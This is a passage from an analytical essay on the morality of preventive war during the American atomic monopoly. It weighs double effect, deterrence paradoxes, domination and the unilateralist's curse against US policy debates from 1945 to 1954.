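A few theorists defend exceptions. David Luban argued in 2004 that preventive war could be legitimate against a "rogue state", meaning one with a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and growing military power. Stalin's government might have met all three criteria, though Luban was writing about much weaker states. In the same year, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed that a state should have to make its case to other countries before using preventive force, and face penalties afterward if its evidence proved false. A UN panel that year wanted such cases to go to the Security Council. None of this would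 have helped the United States in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union could have vetoed the Council's authorization of any attack on itself.

Discrimination raises the question of whether the attacker intends to kill civilians. Under the doctrine of double effect, an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians can be permissible if their deaths are neither the goal nor a means to it, and if the harm is proportionate. One way to apply the doctrine is to ask whether the plan would still work if every civilian survived. Kaysen's proposed raid of 1961 would still have worked, because its targets were bombers and missiles. The hundreds of thousands of people killed would have died because they lived too close to those targets.

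The American war plans of the 1940s are harder to defend. They aimed mainly at industry, but Gentile writes that the planners of Broiler saw the suffering of civilians as "a bonus". A report that the Joint Chiefs approved in October 1945 described using the bomb on population centers to make an enemy yield "through terror and disintegration of national morale". In 1948 another plan, Crankshaft, said it might become advisable to attack the Soviet people directly to break their will. The planners held back because they didn't know whether killing people would have that effect. In such an attack the deaths are the means, so double effect forbids it even if it would end the war quickly.

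Critics of the doctrine reply that a planner can always call the factory the target, and that the workers die either way. Walzer tried to answer this objection by requiring attackers to take active steps to spare civilians, even at some risk to their own soldiers. An atomic bomb that killed 20,000 people to destroy a few factories would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

Russell may not have cared much about these distinctions. Lackey found no moral criticism of the bombing of Hiroshima anywhere in Russell's work, and wondered whether he believed that once a war was worth fighting, little could be said about how people fought it.

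### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Even if bombing Soviet cities would have been wrong, threatening to bomb them might not have been. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a government that can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention will probably prevent the attack, in which case nobody gets hurt. If it fails, retaliating would be pointless slaughter. Most people believe that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, but Kavka thought that this government could be right to form the intention even though acting on it would be wrong.

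A second paradox is that a good and rational leader couldn't sincerely intend to retaliate, because she would know that she'd have no reason to once deterrence had failed. To make the threat real, she would have to become a worse person or hand the decision to someone or something that would retaliate.

Kavka's reasoning fits deterrence better than Russell's ultimatum. A country can comply with a deterrent threat by not attacking anyone, which it ought to do anyway. Russell's demand was much harder to accept, so his threat was more likely to fail, and the West would then have had to carry it out.

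Perkins draws a moral distinction between making a threat one expects to work and making a threat one expects to fail. This distinction is more useful for judging Russell's intentions than for judging the policy. If a war would kill 10 million people, lowering the chance of refusal from 60 to 40 percent reduces the expected deaths from 6 million to 4 million. The threat will now probably work, but making it still risks millions of lives. Perkins himself points out that a person might refuse to play Russian roulette because losing is "all too likely", without thinking it more likely than not.

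Russell later condemned this kind of gamble. In 1959 he compared the superpowers to two drivers playing Chicken, racing toward each other until one swerves, and he blamed both sides for playing. Lackey found no earlier use of the comparison in the leading books on nuclear strategy. Lackey concludes from it that such threats can succeed for one country but bring disaster when both sides rely on them.

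### If nobody died

The objections about killing no longer apply if a country can disarm everyone else at the press of a button, as in Bostrom's thought experiment. With no deaths on the right-hand side of the inequality, even a tiny reduction in the risk of war would satisfy it. But the country would still be taking power over billions of people who had not agreed to it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known account of why that might be wrong in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating or even an order, but he is still unfree, because his comfort depends on the master's goodwill. Everyone under a world ruler would be in the same position, even if the ruler never gave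 a harsh order.

Pettit holds that power doesn't dominate people if they control it, for example through elections, courts and the right to contest decisions. So a world government could be legitimate if its subjects had that control. But one country would press the button without asking the others, and nobody could then make that country share power.

Defenders of a takeover can answer that the existing order also rests on force. Armies drew many of today's borders. Five countries hold vetoes in the Security Council largely because they were on the winning side in 1945. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest have no say in whether a war among those nine ruins their harvests. Many governments also rule without their people's consent. Stalin's subjects could hardly have been more dominated, and some might have welcomed an occupation that ended in free elections, as the Allied occupation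 of western Germany did.

This answer shows that the choice is between more and less domination, but not that a single ruler would mean less. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people have two things to fear from organized violence: anarchy, in which nobody restrains anyone, and hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. He thought nuclear weapons had made anarchy between states too dangerous to continue, and proposed that states restrain one another through measures such as arms control. On this view, a country that disarmed everyone else would end the anarchy between states by creating a hierarchy.

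Saving enough lives could justify taking control without consent. If pressing the button would certainly prevent a war that would kill 200 million people, and its holder would certainly hand power to a body that everyone could vote for, refusing to press it would be hard to defend. But the holder would decide whether to hand over power, and it could change its mind once nobody was able to object.

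### The risk of relying on one judgment

Even a well-meaning government might be wrong about whether a takeover would do good. The risk of a mistaken takeover is greater when several governments could attempt one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a step that would affect everyone. If each acts on her own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group, because only one person needs to overestimate its value.

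Suppose that five governments could each seize control, that doing so would be wrong, and that each has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). If they agreed to act only when at least three were in favor, the chance would fall to about 1 percent.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions. The bidder who values the item most wins, so she may well have paid too much. Likewise, a government that is alone in wanting to take over the world should ask why the others disagree.

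*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. They might talk to one another first, hold a vote, or require more evidence before acting without the others.

Some readers think the unilateralist's curse is given too much weight. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it doesn't affect every agent, since one who knows about the problem can correct for it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people often invoke it to stop others from doing something that might cause harm. Defying the group can also prevent a disaster, as when Stanislav Petrov used his own judgment in 1983 and dismissed a warning of American missiles. But Petrov chose to hold back, and the case for deferring to others is strongest when the act would be irreversible.

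The curse applies only weakly to the atomic monopoly because just one government could have acted. But its leaders faced the same decision repeatedly, since they could decide to wait one year and attack the next, and an attack can't be reversed. If a president has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly deciding to attack, he has a 19 percent chance of doing so within four years.

### How American officials weighed it

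Several American officers and officials thought the bomb had changed what counts as aggression. Gentile quotes a postwar report on the bombing of Japan, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson. The report argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to eventually destroy America. Destroying that force first would be "defensive action and not aggression". By this definition, almost any arms program by a hostile country would justify an attack.

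In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini also asked for a new definition of aggression. It wanted the armed forces to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman with these passages in brackets, explaining that he should decide on so large a change. Defense Secretary Forrestal's covering letter pointed to a proposed law that would require the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack. Truman never adopted the idea, and he wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

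By 1950 the Soviet Union had the bomb, and some Americans wanted to attack before it had many. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper that Truman's advisers finished that April, considered the idea. Supporters of war argued that the Soviets were already at war with the West in every way that suited them, and that democracies might never mobilize without a war. *NSC 68* called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but rejected war on the grounds that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia, and that the long struggle that followed would destroy free institutions in Western Europe.

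The paper also objected on moral grounds. It said a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and the shock of having started the war would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just or that their government had honestly tried everything else, which would make it harder to build a stable order afterward. These were mostly predictions about how people would feel, so the paper treated morality partly as a political matter. It allowed a first strike only if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to begin.

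The argument became public a few months later, during the Korean War. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, spoke at the Boston naval shipyard to an audience of 100,000, according to Time magazine. He said that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". According to *What Are We Waiting For*, an essay on the controversy, he compared this to the American Revolution, in which the patriots had started a war for freedom, and urged Americans to become "aggressors for peace".

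The administration quickly disowned the speech, though Matthews kept his post until the following year. General Anderson, who by then ran the Air War College, reportedly told a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if given the order, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. General Vandenberg, the head of the air force, removed him. In a broadcast on 1 September, Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (Truman Library, 1950).

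The public was less united than Truman's words suggest. According to *What Are We Waiting For*, many Americans supported preventive war because they thought the bomb guaranteed victory, though they knew little about how many bombs the country had or how hard it would be to deliver them.

The idea survived into the Eisenhower administration. Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent* describes a committee under General James Doolittle that in 1953 recommended giving the Soviets a deadline to come to terms. That September, Eisenhower wrote privately to his secretary of state that if the arms race went on indefinitely, duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment.

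He sounded very different in public a year later. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1954), he called preventive war "an impossibility today" because it would leave cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead or injured. When a reporter asked whether his reasons were only military, he said there were moral and political reasons too, but the idea was so unthinkable that he didn't need to discuss them.

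In December 1954, the National Security Council received a draft of its basic policy under which the United States and its allies would rule out preventive war and any attempt to provoke war (National Security Council, 1954). A disputed passage warned that Soviet leaders might start a war first if they thought the United States was bent on one.

### Whether morality or weakness decided

Historians disagree about why the United States never used its monopoly to attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study from the Pentagon's archives, identifies a strong moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason. In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Scott Silverstone similarly argues that a widely shared norm restrained leaders in the early Cold War but had weakened by the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gentile attributes the restraint partly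 to the ideal of never throwing the first punch and partly to doubts about what would justify an attack. He also warns against using Truman's memoirs as a guide to how officers thought at the time, since many officers were planning to win a war by striking first.

Other evidence suggests that moral restraint was weak. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common among American officials and officers in these years. Conscience had not stopped the same government from burning Japanese cities in 1945. Any moral objection Americans had was more to starting a war than to killing civilians in one.

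The two explanations are hard to separate because both would have led to restraint. In 1948 the United States was too weak to win quickly, and attacking would also have looked like aggression. The best test would be a time when it was strong enough and its leaders still refused. The years around 1954 come closest, since Strategic Air Command had become capable and the Soviets could not yet cripple the United States. But hydrogen bombs had made war far more destructive, and the Soviets could already devastate America's allies, so Eisenhower had good practical reasons to refuse.

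Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that policymakers want lessons from the past, while good historians emphasize uncertainty and context. Nobody can tell from this history whether American leaders would have refused a bloodless takeover. Eisenhower's main public objection was the ruined cities, which a bloodless takeover would have avoided, but Truman's objection would still have applied if he meant what he said about dictators.
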